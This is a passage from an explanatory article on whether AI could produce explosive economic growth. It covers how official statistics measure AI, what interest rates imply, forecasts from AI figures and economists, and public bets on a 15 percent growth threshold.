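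Central bankers expect gains of about the same size. The vice-president of the European Central Bank said in December that rapid adoption of AI could raise annual productivity growth in the euro area by up to 0.4 percentage points over the next ten years, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026).

### What official figures miss

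The official figures could be missing some of the gains. The IMF points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as an expense instead of an investment. If a company pays its researchers $1 billion to build a model, the model counts as $1 billion of output when recorded as an investment but as nothing when recorded as a running cost, even though it may be useful for years.

GDP can also fall when a service gets cheaper. Suppose a small business used to pay an accountant $2,000 for its tax return and now gets an equally good one from a $20 AI subscription. If statisticians recognised the two as the same service, they could treat the change as a price cut, which would leave inflation-adjusted output unchanged. Otherwise, measured output would fall until the business spent the savings on something else.

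GDP can also overstate the gains from AI, because it includes spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. A country that has to replace its AI chips every few years can report high output without having more chips. The IMF concludes that current figures overstate AI's immediate contribution because they include the huge spending on equipment, but that they understate its wider effects on productivity.

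None of this could hide explosive growth. American output is roughly $31 trillion a year. If it were growing by 15 percent and the statistics showed 2 percent, they would be missing about $4 trillion of new value a year. Brynjolfsson and Collis estimate that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, about one-fortieth of that missing value. Even if this value had doubled each year since, the latest doubling would have added only about 0.6 percent of output. An error of that size could hide the beginning of an acceleration.

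Growth in physical production would be even harder to miss. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that allows for bad output statistics by also counting energy use. Barnett wins if, before 2043, world output or energy consumption rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak. Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, both in shares of a stock-market fund. Caplan then made a similar bet with Barnett.

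### Signs that would appear first

Ordinary growth so far is only weak evidence against a later acceleration, because AI still does a tiny part of the economy's work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it did about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Suppose AI makes that work 35 percent more productive, as in their modest scenario, which is a logarithmic gain of 0.3. The task-share formula multiplies this by the 1.4 percent and by labour's 60 percent share of income, for a total gain of about 0.25 percent. Each doubling of AI's share of work would double the total gain. If the share doubled every year, AI would add about 0.25 points to productivity growth in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 1 in the third and 2 in the fourth. For the first three years, the gain would be smaller than the ordinary ups and downs in productivity growth.

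Those fluctuations determine how soon anyone could detect faster growth. American growth in a given year is typically about 2 percentage points above or below its average. It would therefore take about 16 years of data to show with 95 percent confidence that average growth had risen from 2 to 3 percent. A rise to 5 percent would take about two years to establish, and a rise to 15 percent would be obvious within one.

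Surveys could distinguish between Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios well before output figures could, provided they measured the share of work done with AI and not just how many people had tried it. If that share grew at a constant percentage rate, it would have to be about 2.5, 5 or 8 percent by mid-2028 to reach the three scenarios' respective 2030 figures.

AI revenue and the share of output that the country invests are most informative together. Growth from copying workers requires the economy to reinvest much more of its output, so the investment share should rise before growth becomes very fast. But investors also fund technologies that disappoint them. AI companies paying for their new chips out of revenue would be better evidence that the loop from output back to AI was sustaining itself. OpenAI's revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025 was less than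 0.1 percent of American output, so it could triple again without visibly affecting the national figures.

Even a clear rise in productivity growth might be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, whose boost to productivity growth faded once nearly everyone had one. The paper contrasts it with the dynamo, which led to one new use of electricity after another, and the microscope, which made research more productive. If AI is like the microscope, discoveries in fields such as medicine and materials should also come faster, and keep coming after most offices have adopted AI.

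### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might reveal an expected acceleration before it happens. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test using real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expected this, lenders would be scarce, borrowers plentiful and real interest rates high. In the standard formula,

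r = ρ + γ × g

r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ (rho) is how impatient people are, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If they were certain of 15 percent growth, it would be 16 percent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that long-term real interest rates tended to be higher in countries where people expected faster growth. Fear that AI would kill everyone should raise rates too, because people would have less reason to save for a future they didn't expect to see. Low rates would therefore be evidence that investors expected neither outcome, though high rates wouldn't show which one they expected.

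In late 2025, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid a real interest rate of about 2.5 percent. Borrowing costs had risen by the autumn of 2026, according to an article quoted by Political Wire, but real rates are still far below what investors would demand if they were confident of explosive growth.

The test is much weaker when the odds of a boom are moderate. The table uses the same values of ρ and γ, with two possible paths for consumption. Consumption either grows by 2 percent a year for 30 years or, in a boom, grows by 2 percent a year for ten years and then by 30 percent a year for twenty.

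| Chance that investors give to the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

A 20 percent chance of the boom adds only 0.8 points to the interest rate on a 30-year bond. In the boom, everyone would be so rich that the bond's payment would hardly matter, so buyers value the bond almost entirely for what it pays if growth stays ordinary. The bond therefore loses about a fifth of its value, which is less than 1 percent a year over 30 years. Today's rates show that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they could be consistent with a one in five chance of it.

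Other forces can easily hide a difference of 0.8 points. The real rate on ten-year American bonds rose from about −1 percent in late 2021 to more than 2 percent two years later, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which would push rates down even if they expect the economy to boom. And money could stay valuable in a much richer world if AI let people buy things they can't buy today, such as another fifty years of healthy life.

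Investors could also be wrong. Someone sure of a boom in fifteen years could bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before the bet paid off. But it could pay off much sooner than the boom itself, because bond prices would fall as soon as other investors came to expect one.

### Forecasts of growth

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The difference comes to nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

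The table compares some of the best-known forecasts. Moll and Imas quote the first three. The figures for Jack Clark and the 2026 survey come from EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports the 2022 figures, which come from a forecasting tournament.

| Forecaster | Affiliation | Date | Horizon | Forecast |
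|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | February 2026 | None given | AI could push growth to 10–15% a year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | AI investor, formerly at OpenAI | June 2024 | The decade ahead | Growth could reach 30% a year or more |
| Sholto Douglas | Researcher at Anthropic | August 2026 | The 2030s | "Economic doublings" |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | October 2026 | 2030 | US output could reach $44 trillion |
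| Moll and Imas | Economists | September 2026 | 10–15 years | 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline |
| Gad Levanon | Economist at the Burning Glass Institute | November 2026 | To 2031 | 3–4% a year without a recession |
| AI experts | Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | To 2100 | 25% chance of a year with world growth above 15% |
| Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | To 2100 | 2.5% chance of the same |
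| Each group surveyed | Forecasting Research Institute survey | 2026 | End of 2030 | About 80% expect a world much like 2026 |

Many of these are not predictions of what will probably happen. Amodei and Aschenbrenner say what growth "could" be, and Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast. Clark attached his figure to singularity-like conditions and called it outlandish. His figure would require growth to average roughly 9 percent a year, starting now, and nearly matches the $44.4 trillion in the extreme Anthropic scenario, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026).

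Douglas's phrase is especially ambiguous. Moll and Imas read it as output doubling every year, but two doublings in the 2030s would require growth of only 15 percent a year, and three only 23 percent.

The four highest figures come from people who work at an AI company or invest in AI, so they have a financial interest in others believing those figures. They also see unreleased models and internal data that outside economists don't. Respondents to the 2026 survey predicted how different the world would look, not how fast output would grow, so a respondent could expect 2030 to look much like 2026 and still expect growth of 5 percent.

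### A bet on 15 percent

A public bet is much less open to interpretation. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of three separate wagers that five people agreed to via X on 15 and 16 August.

| Betting on fast growth | Stake | Betting against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
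| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bettors use BEA's inflation-adjusted series and count only humans in the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

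The bet ends as soon as BEA publishes a qualifying figure. If none has appeared by BEA's first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, Moll and Ho win. For any figure between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for BEA's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter settles disputes. The stakes rise with consumer prices from August 2026, and nobody has to deposit money in advance. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks.

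At these odds, betting on fast growth breaks even if the chance of it is 20 percent. MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance higher and Moll's side lower, but the bet doesn't show by how much. More people may have joined since. In November, EconoTimes reported that the economist Arnold Kling had described a bet in which Moll would pay $80,000 or receive $20,000, with Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's.

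The result won't show whether growth is superexponential. If growth rose steadily from 3 percent to 12 percent by 2033, MacAskill's side would lose even though growth had accelerated dramatically.

### Why the two sides stay apart

Debate has done little to bring forecasters closer to agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts read one another's reasons and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. The median superforecaster's probability that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100 fell from 5 percent at the start to 2.5 percent at the end, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend 20 to 80 hours each over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts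 didn't converge either.

Matt Clancy, the economist who wrote the Asterisk article, thinks the arguments are too weak to change anyone's mind. He gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth passes 20 percent and heads towards infinity under some assumptions but continues as usual under others. A reader who already doubts the assumptions that produce rapid growth learns little from seeing where they lead. Clancy concludes that people's forecasts come mostly from their prior beliefs, formed over a lifetime and mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

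In Asterisk's 2023 debate, Clancy put the probability of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, and Tamay Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Besiroglu started from the earlier accelerations in human history. An economist who starts from 150 years of steady growth in the United States will find explosive growth much less likely.

The two groups also give different weight to bottlenecks. Coey notes that in Jones and Tonetti's paper, output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

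Moll and Imas suspect that AI researchers see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will follow. They also suggest that motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth mathematics play a part. But economists can make a similar mistake, because nearly all their data come from economies in which people did most of the work. On a podcast, Epoch AI staff discussed a forecast of 10 percent growth a year by 2035 and expected economists to call it insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low.

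Both sides can respond reasonably to new evidence and still disagree. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance and another gives it 65 percent. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 10 percent and the second to about 79 percent, so the gap between them grows from 60 percentage points to about 69. For the first person to reach 50 percent, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming. Another model is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, but several years of growth at 8 percent might.
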